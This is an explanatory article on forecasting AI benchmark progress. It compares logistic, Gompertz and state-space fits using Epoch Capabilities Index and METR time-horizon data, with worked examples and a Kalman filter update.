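# Logistic, Gompertz and state-space fits for extrapolating AI benchmark progress

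## What is being extended when an AI benchmark trend is extrapolated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. To extrapolate a benchmark trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past models' scores and reads off its value at a future date. The curve may follow a fixed formula, such as the S-shaped logistic or Gompertz curve, which rises and then levels off. It may also come from a state-space model, a more flexible statistical model whose level and slope can drift as new results arrive. Forecasters fit both kinds of model to a short list of dates and record scores.

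### The floor and ceiling of a score

A benchmark's floor is the score that random guessing would earn on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, points out that this is 25% on questions with four options. For open-ended questions, it is usually 0%. The benchmark's ceiling is nominally 100%, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in the questions can keep models below that. A fitted S-curve also has a ceiling, the value it approaches, which may differ from the benchmark's.

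Near either end of its range, a benchmark score stops separating strong models from weak ones. Ho and colleagues note that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Two excellent models can also both score 100% on an easy test. Models quickly cross the middle range, where scores are informative, and most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

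Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to distinguish reliably and were near the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If the top scores cluster well below that level, the benchmark is called "stagnated", and a new type of model may restart progress. A flat stretch in the scores is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark's ceiling is close.

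### The frontier series

Analysts commonly plot a frontier series, which is the best score so far against release date. They leave out other releases because most were never meant to set a record. For example, on 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The three score 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale explained below. An average over all releases would partly track how many small, cheap models companies choose to sell.

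The table shows one such series in full, as Epoch AI estimated it in 2026. It covers "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, starting with the first in September 2024.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Index score | Days since last record | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 104 | 1.96 |
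| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 16 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.16 |
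| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 0.77 |

Analysts build this series from record scores, so it cannot fall, even if half of all new models are worse than their predecessors. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with scores of 161.06 and 161.59, the record stayed at 162.48. The line stays flat between records and then jumps, at irregular intervals and by irregular amounts.

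Some of the jumps may not be real. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the last two records, Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9), overlap, so their order is uncertain. The series also has a slight upward bias, because a model enters it only if its estimate is higher than every earlier model's, which favours models with positive measurement error.

Thirteen data points is typical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a different quantity and has had about as few. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 11 state-of-the-art models, against 17 in the older version of the same measurements. Some gaps reflect when models were released, but others arise because models weren't measured. METR says on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it skips some releases for lack of capacity. A logistic curve with an unknown ceiling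 has three constants (the ceiling, the speed and the date of the inflection point, where growth starts to slow), which is a lot to estimate from a dozen noisy points.

### Scores, ability indices and time horizons

The simplest quantity to extrapolate is the benchmark score itself. A straight line through rising scores eventually passes 100%, which no model can exceed, so a forecaster needs a curve that levels off. This is the main reason S-curves are popular. The forecast is also useful only for a short time, because it provides no more information once models score near the maximum.

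An index of latent ability avoids the ceiling of a single benchmark by combining many benchmarks. The ability is called "latent" because it is not observed directly but inferred from results on easier and harder tests. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, and a rise of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Old values can shift a little when Epoch AI refits the index with new data.

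The index assumes that one number can sum up a model, but a high score does not guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of task, as timed on human experts, that it has an even chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated horizons of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Tasks can in principle be any length, so the horizon has no known upper limit, but by May 2026 METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

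### How METR gets a horizon

METR starts by paying skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timing them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, and METR uses an estimate where those are missing. Kwa and colleagues describe tasks ranging from picking out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds) through fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (8 hours).

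An AI model then attempts each task several times. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply p drops as tasks get longer.

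Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. The formula gives it a 77% chance of success on 15-minute tasks, 65% at 30 minutes, 50% at one hour, 35% at two hours and 14% at eight. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, a fifth of its 60-minute horizon. This is consistent with the real models in Kwa and colleagues' study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

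An "even chance" is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, so it doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended.

Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans without assuming the shape of that relationship. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rose nearly steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30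 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in the horizon may have required little improvement in ability.

### Two different logistic curves

The logistic curve in METR's method relates task length to the probability that a given AI model succeeds. It levels off at 0 and 1 because it is a probability, and it describes the model at one moment without forecasting progress. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the statistical model used to estimate the horizons does not include release dates, so the growth in horizons over the years is a separate empirical finding.

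A logistic curve in calendar time plots the horizon against the date, and its ceiling would be the longest task length that AI will ever reach with a 50% chance of success. METR fits its logistic across tasks, so a person can accept that curve and reject the calendar-time one without contradiction.

Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. This describes exponential growth with no ceiling, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic in calendar time. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings.

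### What the data cannot settle

Logistic and Gompertz curves are both *monotone*, meaning they never reverse direction, and *saturating*, meaning they approach a finite level in ever smaller steps. An exponential is monotone but not saturating. Since a frontier series is monotone by construction, the fact that it never falls is not evidence for one of these curves over another.

*Interpolation* is estimating a value between dates that already have data, and *extrapolation* is estimating one beyond the last of them. In interpolation, results on both sides constrain the curve, so most reasonable curves give similar answers. In extrapolation, no later results constrain the curve, so the answer depends on the forecaster's assumptions. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon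 of about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra chose 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and raised the forecast to more than 100. The 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

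Cotra's difficulty was partly that the series is *non-stationary*, meaning here that the rule of growth itself changes. The textbook sense is weaker and covers any series whose average changes over time, including any with a trend. If the time horizon doubled every 200 days indefinitely, the rule would be constant and an analyst would find roughly the same doubling time from any starting date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, however, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024. The last figure is based on few models, and METR found that the choice of tasks affects the trend, but a constant rule is hard to reconcile with all three figures. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still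 growing exponentially while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

A forecaster therefore has to choose between a fixed formula and a flexible fit. A fixed formula determines the shape of the curve beyond the data, including its ceiling, so the forecast is only as good as that assumed shape. A flexible fit follows the data more closely, but it also needs a rule for what happens after the last point, such as that the latest slope continues or that it fades.

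Both S-curves and flexible fits can fail badly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, now has an index score of 126.19. Its record stood for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.51. Someone looking at the frontier that day could have drawn an S-curve with a ceiling near 127. A flexible fit that took its slope from the previous year alone would have added a third of a point a year and forecast about 127 for June 2026. The actual record that month was 162.48, far above both the ceiling and the forecast.

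## What do logistic and Gompertz curves assume, and how far apart are their forecasts?

The logistic and the Gompertz are both fixed S-shaped curves, but they assume different rules for how growth slows. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, rank the Gompertz as perhaps second only to the logistic among the S-curves that researchers fit to growth data. The two curves can look almost identical in the middle of the range, so they differ mostly in their forecasts.

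### The logistic curve

The formula for a logistic curve in calendar time is

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the score at date t, K is the curve's ceiling, r sets how fast the score rises, and m is the date of the inflection point. At t = m the exponent is zero, so the score is half the ceiling.

The growth law behind the formula is

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p/K)

where dp/dt is the rise in the score per unit of time. Dividing by p gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 − p/K). This is close to r while the score is low, which is why early logistic growth looks exponential. It drops to half of r when the score reaches half the ceiling, and to a tenth of r at 90% of the ceiling. The growth rate therefore falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

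Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic law in 1838 as a model of population. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts that Verhulst's teacher, Adolphe Quetelet, knew that extending exponential growth leads to impossible numbers and asked Verhulst to look into the problem. Verhulst subtracted a term for the resistance to growth from the exponential growth equation and tried several forms of that term. The simplest, a quadratic, gives the logistic curve.

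Early logistic forecasts set population ceilings too low. In 1845 Verhulst drew the curve through Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and found a ceiling of 6.6 million. The same method gave 40 million for France. By the time Cramer wrote, the two countries had 10.2 and 58.7 million people. In 1847 Verhulst changed the resistance term, which raised the Belgian ceiling to 9.5 million. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed independently rediscovered the curve in 1920 and fitted it to the United States census. It matched the figures from 1790 to 1910 well, but its ceiling was 197 million, and the population later passed 270 million.

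One fix is to let the ceiling rise over time. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (Karim, Bhagat and Bhowmick, 2021) reviews many such models. One, from 1969, gives the American population a ceiling that itself rises along an S-curve, because better housing and food supply allow a country to support more people. The paper also cites a comparison on sales data for 22 electronic products, in which a logistic with a moving ceiling performed 70% better than the ordinary logistic and Gompertz curves. A moving ceiling adds at least one constant to estimate.

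### The Gompertz curve

The formula for a Gompertz curve is

p(t) = K × exp(−exp(−g(t − m)))

where exp(x) means e^x, K and m again stand for the ceiling and the date of the inflection point, and g is a decay constant. The proportional growth rate is g × e^(−g(t − m)), which shrinks by the same percentage in every period. With g = 0.34 per quarter, for example, each quarter's growth rate is 29% lower than the last. Karim and colleagues describe the Gompertz as exponential growth with a continuously decaying rate.

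A growth rate that decays in this way adds up to a finite total. If a score starts at p₀ with growth rate r₀, its logarithm rises by r₀(1 − e^(−gt))/g after a time t, which is never more than r₀/g. The ceiling is therefore p₀ × e^(r₀/g). Because r₀/g is an exponent, small errors in it can change the ceiling substantially. A score that starts at 20% and grows at an initial rate of 0.545 per quarter has a ceiling of 100% if g is 0.339. If g is 0.30, the ceiling is 123%, above the maximum possible score. Forecasters often avoid this by fixing the ceiling, K, in advance.

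Medical statisticians use the same decay to limit exponential forecasts. Naguib, Berché and colleagues (2026), in *PIONEER*, model tumour size in cancer trials. With a constant growth rate, their forecasts rose without limit and overestimated long-term regrowth, so the team let the rate decay. As the decay constant goes to zero, their model becomes exponential again.

The Gompertz curve comes from a model of human mortality. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, in *On the nature of the function expressive of the law of human mortality*, assumed that people lose equal proportions of their remaining power to resist death in equal small intervals of time. The death rate then rises exponentially with age, and Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, notes that it does so over much of adult life. The number of survivors at each age follows an exponential of an exponential, the form later used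 to model growth.

Tjørve and Tjørve report that from the 1920s analysts used the Gompertz curve to forecast tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. Biologists soon fitted it to cattle and clams, and later to tumours. According to *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*, biologists adopted the curve because it matched the growth of many species, and mostly interpreted its constants afterwards. A good Gompertz fit is therefore weak evidence about what drives the growth.

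### Inflection points and the approach to the ceiling

The inflection point is where the score rises fastest. On the logistic curve, the score rises at a speed of r × p × (K − p)/K. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the speed peaks at rK/4 when p = K − p, which is 50% of the ceiling.

To find the Gompertz inflection point, it helps to write the growth law in terms of the score instead of the date:

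dp/dt = g × p × ln(K/p)

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to p is g(ln(K/p) − 1). It equals zero when ln(K/p) = 1, so growth is fastest at p = K/e, or 36.8% of the ceiling, where the rate is gK/e.

The logistic is symmetric, so its slow finish mirrors its slow start. The Gompertz begins to slow after only 37% of its rise, and the remaining 63% takes longer. If both curves have a ceiling of 100% and the logistic has r = 0.5 per quarter, the Gompertz needs g = 0.34 to have the same top speed. The logistic then takes 4.4 quarters to climb from 10% to 50% and another 4.4 to reach 90%, while the Gompertz takes 3.5 and then 5.5.

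Near the ceiling, both curves close a constant percentage of the remaining gap each quarter. That percentage depends on r for the logistic and on g for the Gompertz. With the values above, it is 39% for the logistic and 29% for the Gompertz, so the Gompertz approaches its ceiling more slowly even though the two curves have the same maximum slope.

### Turning the curves into straight lines

With p written as a share between 0 and 1 and a ceiling of 100%, simple algebra turns each curve into a straight line:

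- logistic: ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − m)
- Gompertz: −ln(−ln p) = g(t − m)

The left-hand side of the first line is the logit. If the ceiling is below 100%, a forecaster divides each score by the ceiling before applying either transform. If a benchmark has a guessing floor, the forecaster also rescales scores to measure progress from that floor. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 40% is 15 points above the floor out of a possible 75, so it counts as 20%.

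Plotting the transformed scores is a quick check. If they bend away from a straight line, the curve or the ceiling may be wrong, or the pace may have changed, and the plot alone does not show which. The transforms also magnify small differences near the ceiling. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 on the logit scale, while one from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A single wrongly marked question can therefore tilt the line when scores are high.

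The Richards curve contains both shapes:

p(t) = K × (1 + ν × e^(−r(t − m)))^(−1/ν)

The extra constant ν (the Greek letter nu) sets the height of the inflection point, which is (1 + ν)^(−1/ν) of the ceiling. When ν = 1, the formula is the logistic and the inflection point is at 50% of the ceiling. When ν = 0.5, it is at 44%. As ν approaches zero, (1 + νx)^(−1/ν) approaches e^(−x), so the curve approaches the Gompertz and the inflection point approaches 37%. When ν is above 1, the inflection point is above 50%.

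A forecaster could fit a Richards curve and estimate the shape from the data, but this adds a fourth constant to fit to a short series. Even this extra flexibility may not be enough. Selukar (2025), in *Semiparametric Growth-Curve Modeling in Hierarchical, Longitudinal Studies*, lists the logistic, Gompertz and Richards formulas and warns that real growth curves rarely follow such forms perfectly.

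### Forecasts from five invented scores

The five quarterly scores in this table are invented. The last two columns show them on the two straight-line scales, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Quarter | Score | ln(p/(1 − p)) | −ln(−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −1.386 | −0.476 |
| 2 | 28% | −0.944 | −0.241 |
| 3 | 41% | −0.364 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.663 | 0.878 |

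The simplest way to forecast is to draw a line through the first and last points and extend it by four quarters. On the logit scale, the line rises by 2.050 between quarters 1 and 5. Adding the same amount again gives 2.713 in quarter 9, which converts back to 1/(1 + e^(−2.713)), or 93.8%. On the Gompertz scale, the line rises by 1.354 over the same period, and adding that again gives 2.232 in quarter 9. This converts back to exp(−e^(−2.232)), or 89.8%.

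Now suppose that 6% of the questions have a wrong answer in the answer key, so the highest attainable score is 94%. Dividing each score by 0.94 and repeating the logistic calculation gives 89.6% in quarter 9.

| Quarter | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Gompertz, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| 7 | 84.4% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
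| 9 | 93.8% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| 13 | 99.2% | 97.3% | 93.5% |

Lowering the logistic's ceiling by six points reduces the one-year forecast as much as switching to the Gompertz does. The two resulting forecasts are almost the same in quarter 9, so a result of 90% that quarter could not distinguish them. A year later they are nearly four points apart, because the Gompertz is still rising and the logistic with the lower ceiling is almost flat.

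Close to the ceiling, a gap of four points is a large share of the remaining failures. The forecast failure rate in quarter 9 is 6.2% on the first logistic and 10.2% on the Gompertz, which is about two-thirds higher. The first logistic reaches a score of 95% about 13 months after the last score, and the Gompertz reaches it after about a year and a half. The logistic with a ceiling of 94% never reaches 95%.

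The logistic with a ceiling of 100% comes closest to the three scores in between, missing them by 1.4, 0.1 and 3.8 points. The logistic with the lower ceiling misses them by 1.8, 0.7 and 4.4 points, and the Gompertz by 3.8, 3.1 and 5.8. These misses are weak evidence for any of the curves, because on a benchmark of 200 questions, chance in the selection of questions gives a score of 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points. Fitting the lines to all five points by least squares, instead of only the first and last, gives forecasts of 93%, 89% and 89%, so the comparison changes little. None of these figures has an interval, because calculating one would require a model of the noise.

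### Why the reasons from biology do not carry over

Verhulst's law has a plausible mechanism when it describes a population. Each member can have offspring, so growth is proportional to the number already there, and the members compete for limited room and food. Cramer notes that chemists found the same curve in reactions whose product speeds up the reaction while the raw material runs out. Innovations can spread in a similar way. Young (2006) shows in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that if people adopt an innovation only after hearing about it from an earlier adopter, the share of adopters follows a logistic curve.

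Benchmark tasks do not influence each other the way people do when a product spreads by word of mouth. The product would stop spreading if everyone who had adopted it left town, but if a benchmark's makers deleted every task that AI models had already solved, progress on the remaining tasks would continue as before. Contagion might describe how a training technique spreads between AI companies, and so how the average model improves. It is less relevant to a frontier series, which jumps as soon as one company uses the technique successfully.

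Models also don't use up unsolved tasks as they would a resource. Adding 100 harder tasks to a benchmark would lower every score and create more room for growth without changing the models. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow AI progress, but they would limit what models can do in general, and there is no reason for that limit to match the maximum score on a particular benchmark. AI systems that help build their successors would resemble the early phase of the chemists' reaction. That feedback would speed up progress but would not cause the slowdown that the logistic assumes.

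The shape of an S-curve is not enough to identify its cause. *More on the growth equations* points out that infinitely many differential equations correspond to each growth curve. Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, likewise finds many ways to generate an S-curve in the use of new technologies. Young shows, however, that different mechanisms produce different patterns of acceleration, especially early on, though telling them apart takes plenty of data. The choice of formula can also stay unsettled for decades. Young mentions that early research on the spread of innovations, such as Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, commonly used the logistic, and that a 1980 reanalysis found that the Gompertz modeled Griliches's data better.

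### Task difficulty as a reason for an S-curve

A better reason to expect an S-curve in benchmark scores is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks at nine levels of difficulty, with 4, 7, 12, 17, 20, 17, 12, 7 and 4 tasks from the easiest level to the hardest. If the best model masters one more level each quarter, its score goes 4, 11, 23, 40, 60, 77, 89, 96 and 100%. The model progresses through the levels at a constant pace, but its quarterly gain grows to 20 points and then shrinks back to 4 because there are fewer tasks at the easiest and hardest levels.

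This resembles what Young calls a moving equilibrium, in which a product gets steadily cheaper and each person buys it once the price falls below their threshold. Geroski similarly describes firms with different goals and abilities adopting a technology at different times. Neither account requires adopters to influence one another. In the benchmark version, tasks correspond to buyers, and the rising ability of AI corresponds to the falling price.

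In general, if ability rises at a steady pace, the score at any date is the share of tasks that are easier than the level reached by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. Michael Savageau, writing on biological growth, observed that any growth curve that levels off is also a legitimate cumulative distribution. Each S-curve therefore corresponds to a particular spread of difficulties:

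- The logistic curve follows exactly if the difficulties have a logistic distribution, which is a symmetric bell shape.
- A normal distribution of difficulties gives a very similar curve. Cramer notes that it closely resembles the logistic for scores between 30% and 70%. Beyond that range they separate a little, and a normal curve through the first and last invented scores gives 95% in quarter 9, against 94% for the logistic.
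- The Gompertz curve follows exactly if the difficulties have a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, with a long tail of very hard tasks.

A real model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder. This makes the curve even smoother, and would make it S-shaped even if all the tasks were equally hard.

On this account, the inflection point depends on the test as well as on the pace of AI progress. It comes when the best models reach the difficulty level with the most tasks, so a later slowdown in scores is not a sign that AI progress is slowing. The constant r is the pace of progress divided by the spread of task difficulties. If two benchmarks measure the same ability but one has difficulties spread twice as widely, its r will be half as large.

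The explanation assumes that progress has a steady pace and that the distribution of task difficulty has a single peak. The first assumption may not hold, because the doubling time of METR's time horizon has been shortening. The second fails if half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are very hard, in which case the score will rise, stay near 50% for a while and then rise again. Neither the logistic nor the Gompertz curve has that shape, and a forecaster who fitted either one during the flat stretch would put the ceiling near 50%.

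The difficulty account helps a forecaster choose the ceiling. Instead of fitting a curve, the forecaster can have experts check a random sample of the questions to estimate the share that no model can pass. If they find 12 such questions in a sample of 200, the ceiling is about 94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 90% to 97%.

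## What does a state-space model do that a fixed curve does not?

A forecaster using a fixed curve treats every miss as temporary, so if a score lands above the fitted logistic, they expect later scores to return to the curve. In a state-space model, part of the miss may be permanent because the underlying level or pace has changed, and the next forecast starts from the new level or pace. The forecaster has to specify how large the permanent and temporary errors tend to be. Those sizes also give a forecast interval, which the curves drawn through the five invented scores lacked.

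### State and observation equations

A state-space model has two equations. The state equation describes how an unseen quantity, the state, changes from one date to the next, and the observation equation describes how each measurement depends on the state. For a benchmark, the state could be the score the best AI model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The observation is its score on the few hundred questions in the benchmark.

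One of the simplest models for a rising series is a random walk with drift:

- state: x_t = x_{t−1} + α + w_t
- observation: y_t = x_t + v_t

Here x_t is the state at date t and α is the drift, the average rise per period. The shock w_t and the measurement error v_t are both random with an average of zero. A shock changes the state permanently, because every later value builds on it, while a measurement error affects only one observation. The textbook chapter *State Space Models* uses this model for the Earth's temperature, with readings over land and sea as two noisy measurements of one underlying value.

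The drift in this model is constant. A local linear trend lets the slope change too:

- observation: y_t = μ_t + ε_t
- level: μ_t = μ_{t−1} + β_{t−1} + η_t
- slope: β_t = β_{t−1} + ζ_t

The state now has two elements, the level μ and the slope β, each with its own shocks. Apollo engineers faced a similar problem when they had to estimate a spacecraft's position and velocity from noisy readings taken at irregular intervals.

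The sizes of the two kinds of shock determine how flexible the trend is. If the observations are logits of benchmark scores, the fixed logistic curve is one of the special cases:

| Variance of level shocks | Variance of slope shocks | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% |
| positive | zero | random walk with drift |
| zero | positive | smooth trend whose slope wanders |
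| positive | positive | full local linear trend |

A forecaster can set these variances by judgment or choose the values that make the observed data most likely. The second option needs a long series. With a dozen record scores, the estimated variance of the slope shocks may well be zero even if the slope does change. *State Space Models* warns that these models often have many parameters relative to the available data, and suggests a Bayesian approach, which combines the data with prior knowledge.

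### Why bounded scores belong on the logit scale

The equations above do not keep forecasts between 0 and 100%. A random walk with drift, fitted directly to the invented scores of 20, 28, 41, 50 and 66%, would add the average rise of 11.5 points each quarter and forecast 112% four quarters later. If the model is fitted on the logit scale instead, any forecast converts back to a score between 0 and 100%. The steps also become more comparable, because a one-point gain near the top of the range is a larger step on that scale than a one-point gain in the middle.

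Some evidence suggests that logits suit benchmark data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six AI systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two tests was roughly the same for all six systems on the logit scale, but not on the scale of raw scores or their logarithms. However, six systems is a small sample, and the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic, worked about as well.

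A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so a forecaster has to adjust it slightly or model the number of correct answers directly. Measurement noise on the logit scale also depends on the score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.14 logits at a score of 50% and 0.51 at 98%. A state-space model can allow for this by using a different noise variance at each date, so that a result near the ceiling changes the estimate less.

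The logit is unnecessary for quantities without a ceiling. A forecaster can apply the same models to the Epoch Capabilities Index directly, or to the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard procedure for estimating the state as each new observation arrives. Suppose that after quarter 4 of the invented series, a forecaster puts the state at 0.00 on the logit scale, which is a score of 50%, with a variance of 0.010. The drift is 0.50 per quarter, and the shocks to the state have a variance of 0.010. The measurement error has a variance of 0.020, roughly what a benchmark of 200 questions would give. The update for quarter 5 then has four steps:

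1. Predict the state. The estimate moves up by the drift to 0.50, or 62.2%. Its variance rises to 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020, because a new shock may have occurred.
2. Find the surprise. The actual score is 66%, or 0.663 in logits, which is 0.163 above the prediction.
3. Calculate the weight for the surprise, called the Kalman gain. It is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of that variance and the measurement variance: 0.020/(0.020 + 0.020) = 0.5.
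4. Revise the estimate. It becomes 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.163 = 0.582, or 64.1%. Its variance falls to (1 − 0.5) × 0.020 = 0.010.

The forecaster therefore attributes half of the surprise to real progress and half to luck. If the benchmark had only 50 questions, the measurement variance would be about 0.080 and the gain 0.2, so the estimate would rise only to 63.0%. With 2,000 questions, the gain would be 0.91 and the estimate 65.7%.

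If no result arrives in a quarter, the forecaster carries out the first step and skips the rest. The estimate still moves up by the drift, and its variance grows. This is convenient for AI results, which arrive irregularly.

In a local linear trend, the same surprise also changes the slope. A higher score than predicted may mean the level has jumped, the slope was too low, or both. The filter divides the surprise between level and slope using the covariance of their prediction errors. If that covariance is 0.005 in the example, the slope's gain is 0.005/0.040 = 0.125, and the slope rises from 0.50 to 0.52. This small revision matters over a long forecast because the forecast adds the slope again every quarter.

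### Filtering and smoothing

The 64.1% estimate is *filtered*, meaning that it uses data only up to the date it describes. A *smoothed* estimate also uses later data. In the example, the high score in quarter 5 suggests that the state in quarter 4 was a little higher than first estimated, so smoothing raises the quarter 4 estimate from 50% to 51.0%. The extra data also lowers its variance from 0.010 to 0.0075.

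Smoothed estimates give the best account of the past, but in tests on old data they can make a method look better than it was, because they use results from after the forecast date. Those tests have to use filtered estimates instead. The two are identical at the last observation, so every forecast starts from a filtered estimate.

### A forecast interval for the invented scores

The simplest way to put an interval around the forecast from the five invented scores is to ignore measurement error and treat each logit as the state itself. The four quarterly steps are 0.442, 0.580, 0.364 and 0.663, and their average, 0.512, is the estimated drift. This average depends only on the first and last points, so four more steps of that size give the same forecast as the logistic curve through those two points, which is 2.713 in logits, or 93.8%.

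The variance of the forecast h quarters ahead is

s²(h + h²/m)

where s² is the variance of the past steps and m is their number. The first term, s²h, comes from the h shocks still to come. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which each future step repeats, so it grows with the square of the horizon. Here s² is 0.0181, and h and m are both 4. The two terms are equal, the total variance is 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.381.

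A normal approximation takes 1.96 standard deviations on each side, which gives a 95% interval of 88 to 97%. This interval is too narrow because the approximation treats s² as known, when it is estimated from four steps. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 3.18, which gives an interval of 82 to 98%.

| Method | Forecast for quarter 9 | 95% interval |
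|---|---|---|
| Fixed logistic fitted to all five scores, Student's t | 93% | 89 to 96% |
| Random walk with drift, normal approximation | 94% | 88 to 97% |
| Random walk with drift, Student's t | 94% | 82 to 98% |
| Random walk with drift, Student's t, ceiling of 94% | 90% | 79 to 93% |

The random walk's interval is more than twice as wide as the fixed logistic's, although both use Student's t and the same five scores. Deviations accumulate over time in the random walk, whereas in the fixed logistic each score deviates from the curve independently.

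Five scores are not enough to tell which account is right. If each quarter's score came from a fresh sample of 200 questions, sampling error alone would on average produce about three times as much variation in the steps as these data contain, so the pace may not have varied at all. Benchmarks normally reuse the same questions, which cancels some of the sampling error, but four steps would still be too few to separate the two sources of variation.

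The intervals leave out uncertainty about the ceiling, as the last row of the table shows. If 6% of the answer key is wrong, scores of 95 or 98% are impossible, but the random walk's interval includes them because its ceiling is set at 100%. The interval covers only uncertainty about the path on the logit scale, which is defined using that ceiling.

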